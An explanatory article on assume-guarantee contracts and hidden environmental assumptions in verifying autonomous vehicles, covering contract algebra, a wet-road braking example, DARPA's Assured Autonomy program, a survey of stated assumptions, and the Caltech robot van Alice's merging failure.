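# Environmental assumptions and assume-guarantee contracts in the verification of autonomous systems

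## What an assume-guarantee contract promises

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that the design of a program or machine has a stated property, for example that a car always stops before it reaches an obstacle. Engineers now attempt such proofs for self-driving cars, aircraft and underwater vehicles. Each proof depends on conditions outside the design, such as sensors reading correctly, the road matching the map, other traffic keeping within limits, or attackers lacking certain powers. When one of these conditions fails, the proof no longer applies to what the machine does. An assume-guarantee contract pairs such a condition, called the assumption, with the property that depends on it, called the guarantee.

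### Specifications and behaviors

A test of a car's brakes covers only the runs that somebody tried, while a proof covers every run that a mathematical model of the car allows, which may be infinitely many. A proof needs a formal specification, which is a requirement with a definite mathematical meaning. "The distance to the obstacle stays above zero at every moment" is one, but "the car stops in good time" is too vague.

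*The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) traces the idea behind these contracts to a three-page document that Alan Turing wrote in 1949, and credits Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare with developing it some twenty years later. Hoare's notation was already conditional. In the triple {A} c {B}, the program c is correct if B holds after it runs, provided that A held before. Bertrand Meyer popularized the same discipline among programmers as "design by contract". According to *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018), work on contracts for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls something physical, grew rapidly in the 2000s. An early example, *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007), attaches one or more pairs of assumption and promise to each component.

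A condition at the start is enough for Hoare's programs, which start, run and finish, but a car interacts with its surroundings the whole time it drives, so its assumption has to cover the whole drive. The basic mathematical object is therefore a behavior, which is a complete record of one run. For a car approaching an obstacle, a behavior might record the speed, remaining distance, brake command and road grip at every moment. A component is the set of behaviors it can exhibit, and a property is the set of acceptable behaviors. Proving that component M has property P means proving M ⊆ P, that is, that every behavior of M is in P. Two components working together allow only the behaviors that both allow, so the combined system is the intersection of their sets.

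### The contract and its algebra

A contract is a pair C = (A, G), where the assumption A and the guarantee G are both sets of behaviors. A component M satisfies the contract when

M ∩ A ⊆ G.

A component satisfies the contract when every behavior of the component that lies in A also lies in G. Behaviors outside A never count against the component, so adding them all to the guarantee, which replaces G with G ∪ ¬A, doesn't change which components satisfy the contract. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) calls this the saturated form. The two formulas that follow apply only to contracts in this form.

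Refinement determines when one component can replace another. Contract C2 refines C1 if A2 ⊇ A1 and G2 ⊆ G1. A larger A places fewer demands on the environment, and a smaller G allows the component fewer behaviors, so a replacement may assume less and guarantee more. For example, tires that allow a deceleration of 6 m/s² on wet and dry roads can replace tires that allow it only on dry roads. Tires that allow 8 m/s² only on dry roads without gravel cannot replace the dry-road tires, despite the stronger guarantee, because they assume more about the road.

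Composition gives the contract of a system made of two parts:

G = G1 ∩ G2

A = (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2)

The guarantee is that the system delivers what both parts deliver. The assumption A combines A1 ∩ A2, where the environment meets both parts' conditions, with an extra term, ¬(G1 ∩ G2). Incer Romeo explains this term with an example of two amplifiers in a row. The first needs an input below 2 volts in size, the second needs one below 1 volt, and each passes its input on unchanged. The second amplifier's condition concerns the wire between the two, which a user of the whole device never sees. But the first amplifier's guarantee makes that wire equal to the outside input, so the user only has to supply an outside input below 1 volt. This is insufficient only in behaviors where an amplifier breaks its own guarantee. The term ¬(G1 ∩ G2) adds exactly those behaviors to A, which is harmless because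 correct amplifiers never produce them.

When components are composed, one component's guarantee can satisfy another's assumption, and only the remaining assumptions apply to the outside environment. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela, Graebener and colleagues, 2023) describes a software tool that computes compositions. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) includes the same composition formula in a machine-checked development.

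Contracts between parts can fail when their assumptions are circular. Suppose two delivery robots approach a junction, and each has a contract to slow down on the assumption that the other slows down. If both arrive at full speed, both assumptions are false, so both robots satisfy their contracts even though they collide. Kanno and colleagues give conditions that rule this out for networks whose overall specification is a set of requirements on the individual parts. Each part's required behavior must satisfy what its neighbors assume about it, and arrows drawn from each part to every neighbor whose assumption it is physically able to violate must not form a loop. An older remedy makes each part keep its guarantee one time step longer than its assumption has held, so that neither robot can be the first to speed up. But this needs controllers with that stronger property, and no general method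 exists for building them.

### A car on a wet road

A car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its sensor detects obstacles 60 m ahead and its software takes 0.5 s to react. With speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a).

On a dry road the brakes can slow the car at 6 m/s². The car covers 10 m before braking begins and about 33 m while braking, so it stops after about 43 m, about 17 m before the obstacle. On a wet road the same brakes can slow it at only 3 m/s². The braking distance doubles to about 67 m, which brings the total to about 77 m, and the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

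Here are the contracts of the parts, and what became of each in the rain.

| | Assumption | Guarantee | On the wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Visibility is clear | Detects a stationary obstacle 60 m ahead | Assumption true, guarantee delivered |
| Software | Speed is at most 20 m/s; detection comes at 60 m | Commands full braking within 0.5 s | Assumption true, guarantee delivered |
| Brakes | The road has grip for 6 m/s² | Slow the car at 6 m/s² or more | Assumption false |
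| Whole car | Clear visibility, at most 20 m/s, grip for 6 m/s² | Stops before the obstacle | Assumption false |

The friction assumption was part of the brake contract. No other part's guarantee could discharge it, because neither a sensor nor a computer can give a road more grip, so it became part of the whole car's contract when the contracts were composed. The sensor and the software met their contracts. The brakes did not deliver 6 m/s², but their contract required that only on a road with enough grip. Neither the components nor the car as a whole broke a contract, so the crash does not invalidate the proof.

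In *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Graebener, Incer and Murray assign a contract one of three values. It is ACTIVE when the assumption and guarantee both hold, FAIL when the assumption holds but the guarantee does not, and IDLE when the assumption is false. In their simplified model of a robot car, the component that controls the car's motion assumes "no icy roads", and the perception component assumes "no poor visibility". They use the three values to trace a system failure back to a component, and a component whose assumption was violated cannot be blamed. They acknowledge that this rule can miss faults. If the brake pads in the example had also been worn through, the record of the wet-road crash could not have revealed it, because an IDLE contract permits any behavior.

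A contract that counts as met only because its assumption was false is a case of vacuous satisfaction. In the extreme, a contract with an empty A is one that every component satisfies, including a car with no brakes. Benveniste and colleagues have a term that rules this out: a contract is compatible only if at least one environment can meet its assumption. That is a low bar. The brake contract clears it easily, as dry roads exist, and it was still vacuous on the day that mattered. (A controller with some influence over its surroundings can even bring the vacuity about by its own actions.)

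### An "if" or an obligation

Whether the contract let the car's builders off too lightly depends on how one reads the assumption. *OCRA*, a paper by Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta on a tool for checking contracts, describes two readings. In much of the literature, the contract means only "if A holds, then G holds", and no one in particular is responsible for ensuring that A holds. Some authors call such assumptions weak. In contract-based design, as Cimatti and colleagues practice it, the component must satisfy "if A then G", and the environment must satisfy A, with every one of its behaviors lying in A. If the environment does not satisfy A, the component is incompatible with it, and the design is wrong even though the component is fine.

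This second reading creates extra work, but that work can reveal a missing assumption before anyone builds the system. When a designer splits a system into parts, the tool of Cimatti and colleagues generates logical formulas that are all valid if and only if the split is correct. One formula states that the parts' contracts together imply the contract of the whole. For each part, another formula states that the whole system's assumption, together with the other parts' contracts, implies that part's assumption. Suppose a carmaker promises that its car stops before obstacles at up to 20 m/s in clear visibility, but leaves out the road surface. The formula for the brakes then states that clear visibility, a speed of at most 20 m/s, a working sensor and working software together imply good grip. This is false, and a checker can return a wet road as a counterexample.

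The maker can repair the design by adding the assumption "the road has grip for 6 m/s²" to the contract of the whole car. All the formulas are then valid. But the assumption has only moved from the brakes to the car, and nothing outside the car, such as the weather, has a contract that could discharge it. So even under the stricter reading, an assumption remains that no proof about the design can remove, and somebody has to deal with it by other means, such as measurement, monitoring or restrictions on use.

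### From the model to the road

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give a formula for this last step. They distinguish an abstract guarantee Ĝ, a property that someone has proved of a model, from an operational guarantee G, the same property holding of the deployed system. Four things enter the formula: the real system w, the environment e in which it operates, the model m, and the artifacts x that went into the design, such as training data, calibration records or neural networks trained in advance. Together they make up a configuration u = (w, e, m, x), and the claim is

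(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G),

where ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model with its artifacts satisfies the abstract guarantee, and the assumption holds of the whole configuration, then the real system in its real environment satisfies the operational guarantee. In the wet-road case m is the stopping-distance formula with a = 6 m/s², and Ĝ is true. The assumption is false, because this road does not match that model. Nothing follows about G.

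A false assumption does not imply that the guarantee fails. On a damp road that allows braking at only 5 m/s², the assumption is false, but the car still stops in 50 m. Li and colleagues define an assumption as a necessary condition for the guarantee, but their formula makes it part of a sufficient one. Here the assumption is not necessary, because the guarantee also holds when the grip allows between 4 and 6 m/s². The weakest assumption, meaning the least demanding one that still suffices, is grip for slightly more than 4 m/s². Using it extends the guarantee to more roads at no extra hardware cost, but gives up a margin that was implicit in the stricter assumption.

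The A in this formula covers more than the A in a contract. A contract is a statement about behaviors, and Incer Romeo points out that contracts are written only after the modeling decisions have been made. If the model has no variable for road grip, no contract over that model can include it. In the formula of Li and colleagues, the assumption is about how the model relates to the world, so it also covers what the modelers left out. They require it to be falsifiable, and when collecting assumptions from the literature they excluded sentences such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably", which no observation could contradict.

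### Where an assumption can hide

Often nobody wrote the assumption down. Benveniste and colleagues see this mostly between companies. A supplier builds a part to a specification that omits some condition of its use, and the omission is discovered when the parts are integrated. They consider stating these conditions a main benefit of contracts, because an explicit assumption assigns responsibility to someone. Researchers also leave assumptions unstated. In a survey of 104 papers, Li and colleagues found that many analyses depend on an unstated assumption that sensing is accurate.

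An assumption can also sit inside the model of the plant, which is the physical system being controlled. If the analyst of the braking car had written a = 6 m/s² into the equations of motion as a constant, the model would never show a car braking at 3 m/s². The contract would list clear visibility and a speed limit, and every check would succeed, but friction would appear nowhere as an assumption. Similarly, a model in which the sensor returns the true distance at every instant assumes that no measurement is ever late, noisy or missing. Li and colleagues present a paper by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay as an example of how to avoid this problem. Its safety guarantee comes with a stated limit on how many measurements may go missing in any stretch of a given length, which engineers can compare with a sensor's log.

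With neural networks, the assumption can come from the training data. Suppose the car's sensor relies on a network that learned to recognize obstacles from pictures taken on dry days, and the proof uses its error rate on similar pictures. The proof then depends on what Li and colleagues call the "no distribution shift" assumption, that what the system encounters in operation follows the same statistical pattern as the data used to train and calibrate it. Rain could break both this assumption and the friction assumption, so multiplying their separate probabilities of failure would underestimate the risk that both fail together.

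Initial conditions are the easiest assumptions to overlook, perhaps because every proof has them. The braking proof assumes that the car starts at no more than 20 m/s, with the obstacle at least 60 m away. It doesn't cover a car travelling at 25 m/s, which needs about 65 m to stop even on a dry road, or a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van 30 m ahead. Li and colleagues found that many claims of safety hold only from a declared set of starting states, and they warn that later users may mistake such a claim for a global one.

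Manufacturers usually publish an operating domain rather than these assumptions. The domain, called the operational design domain for road vehicles, is the set of conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic in which the system is meant to work. Different people write the domain and the assumptions for different purposes, and the guarantee covers the domain only if every condition inside it also satisfies the assumptions. "Public roads in daylight at up to 72 km/h" includes wet roads, which the proof for the braking car doesn't cover. The manufacturer could exclude rain from the domain, lower the speed limit in rain to about 17.5 m/s, or fit a sensor that sees 77 m ahead. The first two options require someone to notice, while driving, that the road is wet. An instrument shows the car's speed, but the grip of the next 60 m of road is hard to know until the brakes are on.

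## How DARPA's Assured Autonomy program made evidence conditional

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, tried to handle such assumptions by checking them while the machine runs. Its Assured Autonomy program, announced in August 2017 (DARPA 2017), concerned driverless vehicles, drones and other machines that rely on machine learning.

### Assurance for systems that change

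Sandeep Neema, the program's manager, argued that existing assurance methods assume that a system does not learn or change after deployment. Engineers follow a safety standard during development and test the product, and everyone then relies on the results while the product is in service. If a component keeps learning in the field, those results may no longer describe the product.

One alternative is to count accidents and show that an autonomous vehicle has no more than a human driver. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing for prospective contractors, cited an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that this would take 11 billion miles of driving, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation reduces the number of physical trials, but DARPA considered it weak evidence about rare, severe events.

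Neema used a car's brakes as an example. Engineers can assure the safety of electronic brakes that a driver operates with a pedal, but in his view they could not do so once a camera, a neural network that recognizes obstacles, and a controller that learns the car's dynamics trigger the brakes.

The program's approach was "continual assurance", which its official page, DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, defines as assurance of safety and correct function that engineers provide "provisionally at design time" and then monitor, update and evaluate during operation. The page's definition of a learning-enabled component is broad enough to include both an image classifier that stops learning before delivery and a controller that continues to adapt. Even the classifier needs continual assurance, because its surroundings can come to differ from its training data.

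### Evidence with a condition attached

Neema built the program around the assurance case, which he defined as a chain of reasoning that establishes a claim from given evidence. It is usually a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it, and test results, proofs or other engineering records at the bottom. For the braking car, the main claim might be that the car, travelling at up to 20 m/s, stops before reaching any stationary obstacle. The narrower claims would cover the sensor, the software and the brakes, each with its own evidence.

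Neema's diagrams mark ordinary evidence as E. Verification, simulation and testing of a learning-enabled system produce weaker evidence, which he called conditional and marked as E′. He paired it with monitors and guards that work during operation. The brief does not put this into logic, but it has the structure of an assume-guarantee contract. Design-time work establishes that if assumption A holds, so does guarantee G. A run-time monitor checks A, and a guard has to restrict what the system does when A fails.

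HRL Laboratories, one of the program's contractors, applied this to the assumption that failed on the wet road. *The ExACT Tools for Safe Autonomy* (2018) explains that safety proofs often need hypotheses about friction, the condition of the tires or their responsiveness, and that run-time monitoring is partly meant to track whether these stay valid. Galois' *Assured Learning* describes another team's plan for software that, when a design-time assumption fails, reassesses the level of assurance and then informs the user or changes its behavior.

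The monitor also has to detect a false assumption early enough for the car to respond. Suppose the braking car can measure grip only by braking. It detects the obstacle at 60 m and travels 10 m before the brakes engage, when the monitor measures that the road allows a deceleration of only 3 m/s². The car needs about 67 m to stop and has 50 m left, so it crashes even though the monitor correctly reported the false assumption. A monitor that measured grip earlier in the drive could have limited the speed to about 17.5 m/s, at which the stopping claim also holds on this road. This further assumes that the road ahead is no more slippery than the road already measured.

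### The program's plan and its test vehicles

DARPA divided the work into four technical areas. Teams in the first built design and verification tools and produced the evidence. The second area covered monitors, the enforcement of safety limits, and learning methods that respect those limits. Neema told bidders that the conditions to monitor and the assumptions to validate might come from the design-time teams in the first area, so the plan provided for one group to pass its assumptions to another. Teams in the third area assembled the evidence into a dynamic assurance case, which software can re-evaluate during operation. The fourth area supplied the vehicles.

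The brief scheduled three phases over four years, from 2018 to 2022, with these targets as an illustration:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-enabled components | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Dimensions of the system model | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Monitoring overhead | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in the assurance case | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials, relative to 10,000–100,000 at the start | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

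The target of 1,000 pieces of conditional evidence measures how large a case the tools can handle, and a larger case isn't necessarily stronger. If a claim needed 1,000 independent conditions to hold, and each held 99.9% of the time, all of them would hold only about 37% of the time. Although real conditions are rarely independent and a good case has alternative branches to fall back on, each added condition is still another way the guarantee can fail.

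Some researchers wanted the case to include a degree of confidence as well. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) proposes "assurance measures", which calculate at run time how confident one can be that a stated property holds, and describes their use on an aviation platform with a neural network. The paper leaves the assurance of the measures themselves to future work. A confidence figure computed from sensor data also depends on assumptions that need to be checked.

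The first phase used vehicles on land, in the air and under water. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), Boeing worked with the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT on an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. HRL Laboratories worked with an Army vehicle center on the Polaris MRZR, a military off-road vehicle. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that inspects structures on the seafloor.

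The HRL team first computed situations in which the vehicle's AI would behave unsafely, then confirmed the unsafe behavior in simulation. On the vehicle itself, a learned component classified laser measurements as ground or obstacles. HRL had proved certain mathematical properties of this component, and a separate monitor measured how far the vehicle deviated from the mathematical model behind the proofs. The proofs apply to the vehicle in operation only if the model fits it, and the monitor checked this assumption.

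DARPA reported successes on all three vehicles, but its account includes no count of runs, false alarms or missed hazards. The account is therefore evidence that the methods worked in chosen demonstrations, but not of how reliably they would work elsewhere. Neema listed better coverage of hazards and robustness to environmental change as work for the second phase. The program's public legacy is largely software, including the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, whose tools include a design studio for systems with learned components and a language for writing monitors. DARPA followed Assured Autonomy with a program on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which represents facts and rules explicitly.

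### Contracts around a neural network

Collins Aerospace, with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, based its approach on formal contracts for every component of a system, including the learned ones. The engineers described the aircraft's computer system in AADL, a standard language for the architecture of embedded systems, and checked the contracts with the AGREE tool. As *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) explains, AGREE replaces the inner workings of each component with its contract. It then verifies the requirements at each level of the system using the contracts from the level below, so it never has to analyze the whole system at once.

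A contract concerns only what goes into a component and what comes out, so writing one for a neural network is no harder than writing one for a brake. For a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centerline of a taxiway, the contract might be "if the camera image is clear, the estimate is within one meter". Showing that the network satisfies the contract is harder. Darren Cofer, who led the Collins team, explained why in a talk, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020). Aviation standards require evidence that software does what its requirements state and nothing else. Engineers normally provide it by tracing each piece of code to a requirement and checking that their tests exercise all of the code. Nothing in the code of a neural network corresponds to a requirement, and Cofer later noted in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023)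 that tests can easily exercise all of a network without revealing unintended behavior.

The team therefore designed the system so that its safety did not depend on the network's contract. Several monitors, built from conventional algorithms, independently estimated the aircraft's position. A selector chose the most trustworthy estimate, and a contingency manager ordered the aircraft to slow or halt when necessary. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager, along with proofs of their correctness, from formal specifications. If the monitors issue alerts in time and the aircraft responds to the commands, it stays on the taxiway whether or not the network is accurate. A bad network then affects performance by causing needless stops.

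Collins used another tool, Resolute, to record this reasoning in an assurance case, with the argument tied to the architecture model. One branch of the argument covered the diversity of the monitors, and another covered the proofs for the selector and the contingency manager. In the first-phase demonstration, the monitors intervened to keep a taxiing aircraft safe despite a simulated defect in its network.

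This design replaces an assumption about images with assumptions about other data, such as the braking profiles, runway database and camera calibration in Cofer's diagram of the demonstration. If engineers recorded a braking profile on dry pavement and the pavement is now wet, a halt order that looks timely may come too late. The replacement is still useful when the new assumptions are easier to check, and a braking profile is much easier to check than a neural network's response to every possible image. Cofer himself questioned whether engineers can always define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. For a task such as recognizing pedestrians, the monitor may also need a neural network.

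In the second phase, the team moved on to collision avoidance in flight, aiming to keep a required separation "given assumptions about traffic behavior".

### What 104 papers stated

A monitor can check a condition only if somebody has written it down. Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 to see how often researchers do so. Of these papers, 43 dealt with verification, 36 with control and 25 with run-time assurance. Li and colleagues derived their categories from the papers, using a social science method called grounded theory.

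They first marked every passage that stated a guarantee, an assumption behind it, or what would happen if the assumption failed. They included phrases such as "provided that" and "subject to" as well as "assume". They then sorted the 423 assumptions under 14 tags and the 321 guarantees under 9, revising the tags until new passages fitted without changes. Finally, they grouped the 14 assumption tags into four categories. One assumption can carry several tags. For example, a time limit on a perception system counts under both timing and perception. The shares below are therefore out of 637 tag assignments.

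| Category | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Modeling | 53.8% | The mathematical representation, its fit to the real system, properties of neural networks |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Surroundings, other agents, human behavior, faults and attacks, outside tools such as simulators |
| Physical | 18.7% | Real dynamics, limits of motors and brakes, timing, starting states |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | Sensing and perception |

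The 8.5% for sensing and perception comes to about 54 tags. Even if each was on a different paper, about 50 of the 104 papers would have none. Safety was the most common guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the support for safety than of the support for performance or for the claim that a workable plan exists. Li and colleagues found this surprising because a missed obstacle or an outdated detection can lead directly to a crash.

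Assumptions specific to neural networks were also rare. Most papers with a learned component treated it as a more general object, such as a smooth function. If the guarantee later fails, a reader cannot tell whether anyone had examined the network's properties or whether the network was at fault. Papers did state starting conditions for both safety and robustness guarantees. Two methods called "robust" may therefore cover conditions that do not overlap.

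A low count is difficult to interpret because it can miss assumptions that nobody wrote down. For example, one paper about the braking car might require that the sensor's error stay below 0.5 m, that its delay stay below 50 milliseconds, and that it miss no more than two readings in ten. Another might treat the sensor as perfect without saying so. The first paper would add three sensing assumptions to the count and the second would add none, although the second assumes far more. A low count could also mean that a proof doesn't depend on sensors, or that its sensing assumption is part of the system model and received a modeling tag. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their broad tag for system abstraction, which accounts for 35.5% of all tags, may include some assumptions of this kind.

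Separating these explanations would require reworking the proofs, for instance by adding sensor noise to each model and checking whether the guarantee still holds. The survey did not do this, so it cannot show how many guarantees have a hidden dependence on sensors. The low count does mean that an engineer building monitors from these papers would often find no sensing condition to monitor.

The sample favors papers with explicit guarantees, so it probably over-represents modeling and verification. It excludes security, real-time scheduling and human interaction. The authors coded the material by hand, with two people coding 10–20% of it as a check. They caution that page limits and academic writing habits may explain some omissions, and that engineers of deployed systems may keep better records than researchers publish.

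Li and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Authors should declare whether a guarantee depends on the starting state. If it does, they should report the shape and size of the permitted set and how the result changes with its size.
- They should state what they require of sensors and perception, such as limits on noise, delay and missed detections, and test how the guarantee changes as these limits loosen.
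- They should report basic properties of any neural network involved, such as a bound on how sharply its output can change with its input. Benchmarks should include variants in which only the network differs.
- They should report uncertainty in a common form.

For uncertainty, they propose the form

Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability covers what happens in operation, and the outer one covers the data that engineers happened to collect beforehand. With α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of possible data collections would yield a car that stops in time on at least 99.9% of its drives. Stating both probabilities separates the risk of failing to stop from the risk of having collected unrepresentative data, which a single figure such as "99.9% safe" does not do. Both numbers still depend on there being no distribution shift.

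### Recent work on continual assurance

Later researchers have tried to connect the assumptions behind a proof more directly to the assurance case. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a framework that covers design, operation and later modification. At design time, engineers label each claim that depends on a run-time condition and give it the identifier of a monitor. If the monitor detects a violation, the claim is marked "Reopened" and a log of the event is attached. After a software update, the labels help engineers find the claims that need new evidence, and an estimate of the cost of that evidence helps them decide where to begin.

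Abeywickrama and colleagues use the example of a robot that patrols a nuclear storage facility. A safety controller lets it drive at full speed when the radiation reading is green, slows it at amber and stops it at red. One of the formal checks compares the controller with a specification that pairs each reading with the correct speed. The check doesn't cover whether the reading is accurate, so if a faulty sensor reports green in a room with dangerous radiation, the controller meets its specification by driving on at full speed. The framework allows for a sensor monitor, but the team has so far built only the design-time part. Their software automatically regenerates part of the assurance case when a specification changes, while engineers insert the labels for run-time conditions by hand. They leave monitors and learned components to future work.

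In October 2026, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues extended the idea to foundation models, the large, broadly trained models behind chatbots and some newer robots, in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They do not expect anyone to verify such a model as a whole in the near future. They want engineers to write assume-guarantee contracts for the learned components, covering sensor quality, delay, operating domain and distribution shift. They stress that such a contract documents expectations and is not itself a guarantee. When the contract's assumptions fail, the component should report "unknown" instead of passing on a doubtful answer. A monitor then either leaves the learned controller in charge or switches to a simpler, verified one.

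The agenda also gives more detail on how an assurance case changes over time. A shift in the data can invalidate the tests that engineers used to set a monitor's alarm threshold, even if the system remains safe. Engineers can replace a component without reopening the whole case if the new component meets the same contract. Foundation models could draft contracts and monitors if independent tools check the drafts. Such tools can establish that a monitor matches its specification, but engineers need tests and human review to judge whether the specification includes the right assumptions.

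Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some conditions cannot be monitored because they concern the future or a physical state that no sensor measures. They also describe a failure that a monitor can miss. If the perception system leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene, the planner can respond correctly to that description, and a monitor that relies on it will miss the error. Detecting the error requires information that does not pass through the faulty component, such as data from a second sensor.

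## Road geometry and terrain: the robot car Alice and the F-16's ground-collision system

A run-time monitor is useful only if the response to its alarm improves the situation. In 2007, a driverless van called Alice braked whenever it strayed too far from its planned path, and at one sharp turn the braking made it stray further. Its designers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) had never written down which paths the van could follow. The F-16 fighter's ground-collision system also relies on an assumption, about the shape of the terrain, but its engineers identified it early, measured the likely errors and left a margin for them.

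### Alice at the intersection

Alice was Caltech's entry in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles in traffic. Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013) describe Alice as a Ford van with ten cameras, eight laser scanners and 25 processors, and report that a team of 50 had worked on it for 15 months. DARPA received 89 applications and invited 35 teams to a qualifying event in Victorville, California.

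One of the three tests there involved merging into traffic. Each vehicle had to stop at a T-junction, turn left into a stream of 10 to 12 cars with human drivers, and then keep circling a loop for 30 minutes (Wongpiromsarn, 2010, *Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Embedded Control Systems*). Alice had two attempts. In both, it stuttered at the corner of a sharp turn in the middle of an intersection and almost caused a collision. *Sensing, Navigation and Reasoning Technologies for the DARPA Urban Challenge* (Burdick, duToit and colleagues) reports that Alice completed the other two tests but failed to qualify because of the merging test.

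Three parts of the van together produced this behavior. The path planner generated waypoints from the road map, the obstacles and the route. The controller steered along the straight segments between the waypoints, and at low speeds it limited how quickly the wheels could turn, to protect the steering mechanism. A separate obstacle-avoidance program braked hard when the van came too close to an obstacle or strayed too far from its path.

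When Alice entered a sharp left turn slowly, the steering limit prevented it from following the path. It strayed, and the obstacle-avoidance program braked, which lowered the speed and tightened the steering limit further. To complete the merge, the planner then generated a new path with an even sharper turn, and the cycle repeated.

The planner's design relied on the controller to follow any path it received, while the controller's design relied on the planner to send only paths that the van could follow at its current speed. Both assumptions were false, and the team had not written them down. It had tested each component against what Mitra and colleagues call "reasonable-sounding but informal assumptions" about the others. More than 300 miles of driving and thousands of hours of simulation had not exposed the problem, because it appeared only when a sharp turn, low speed and braking coincided.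 The team's own software contained everything needed to find it, which would not be true of a problem that depended on the grip of a wet road.

### A proof that produced the missing contract

Members of the team then looked for conditions under which Alice would stay near its path. *Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems* (2008) gives a first version of their proof, and *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, by Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues, gives a fuller one. Their model contains only the van and its controller. The planner and the obstacle-avoidance program are part of the environment and can send a new path or a brake command at any moment.

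The controller works with two errors. The deviation e is the van's sideways distance from the path, and the heading error θ is the angle between the van's direction and the path's. The controller's steering command is

φ = −k₁·e − k₂·θ,

where k₁ and k₂ are fixed positive numbers, so larger errors produce a stronger correction. The model also caps the steering angle at δ·v, where v is the speed and δ is a constant. This is a cautious simplification of the real van's limit on how quickly the wheels could turn. With δ = 0.1 and a wheelbase of 3.5 m, two of the values that Wongpiromsarn and colleagues tried, a van moving at 5 m/s can steer at 0.5 radians and follow a circle with a radius of 6.4 m. At 2 m/s it can steer at only 0.2 radians, and the tightest circle has a radius of about 17 m. A human driver slows down to take a tight corner, but slowing down made the corner impossible for Alice.

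The proof uses an invariant, which is a set of states that the van cannot leave once it is inside. A state belongs to the set if it meets three conditions:

- The deviation is at most ε.
- The steering command is at most φ₀, an angle that the wheels can physically reach.
- The speed is low enough for the controller to keep up, and high enough for the cap δ·v to allow steering at φ₀.

A limit on deviation alone would not be enough, because a van at the edge of the permitted strip and pointing away from the path would leave the strip a moment later.

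To show that the van stays inside the set, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues examine its motion at the set's edges. The controller recalculates the steering every Δ seconds and holds it constant in between. If it last recalculated near an edge, the resulting motion at that edge points back into the set. If it last recalculated farther away, at a distance c from the edge, the van needs at least c/b seconds to get there, where b is the fastest rate at which the van's state can change. As long as Δ is no greater than c/b, the controller recalculates before the van reaches the edge. The argument does not require solving the van's equations of motion.

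So far this covers a single straight segment. At a waypoint, the path changes direction by an angle σ, and the heading error jumps by the same amount. The van's errors shrink as it drives along a segment, so a longer segment leaves room for a larger jump at its end. If the largest possible steering command has shrunk from φ₀ to φₙ by the end of the segment, the turn must satisfy

k₂·|σ| ≤ φ₀ − φₙ − (two smaller correction terms).

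If k₂ = 1, φ₀ = 0.5 and the correction terms are ignored, a long segment that reduces φₙ to 0.2 allows a turn of 0.3 radians, or about 17 degrees. A short segment that reduces φₙ only to 0.4 allows a turn of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. A similar inequality limits the deviation.

The proof therefore holds under conditions that other parts of Alice have to meet:

- **Path planner, every path:** each segment has a minimum length, and each turn is gentle enough for the length of the segment before it.
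- **Path planner, new paths:** a replacement path starts at the van's current position and points roughly where the van is heading, and the van is not moving too fast when it arrives.
- **Obstacle avoidance:** the program brakes only when the van is well above its minimum speed, and releases the brakes before the speed falls that low.

These conditions are the assumption of a contract that guarantees the van stays within ε of its path and reaches each waypoint in turn. If the planner also keeps every path at least ε from obstacles, the van doesn't hit them. The planner can meet its part of the assumption on its own by comparing lengths, angles and speeds before it sends a path.

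The conditions also show a mistake in the original design, which allowed both sharp turns and braking at low speed. The team had not quantified the trade-off between them. A larger φ₀ allows sharper turns but raises the minimum speed, because the wheels must be free to steer at φ₀. With δ = 0.1, a φ₀ of 0.5 requires a speed of at least 5 m/s. Halving φ₀ would let the van brake down to 2.5 m/s, but the planner would have to send gentler turns.

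Wongpiromsarn and colleagues concluded that the software design was "not inherently flawed" and blamed the choice of parameters. In their simulation of a sharp left turn, a van on a path that met the conditions finished in 9.6 seconds. On a path that violated them, the van stuttered as Alice had and took 25.7 seconds.

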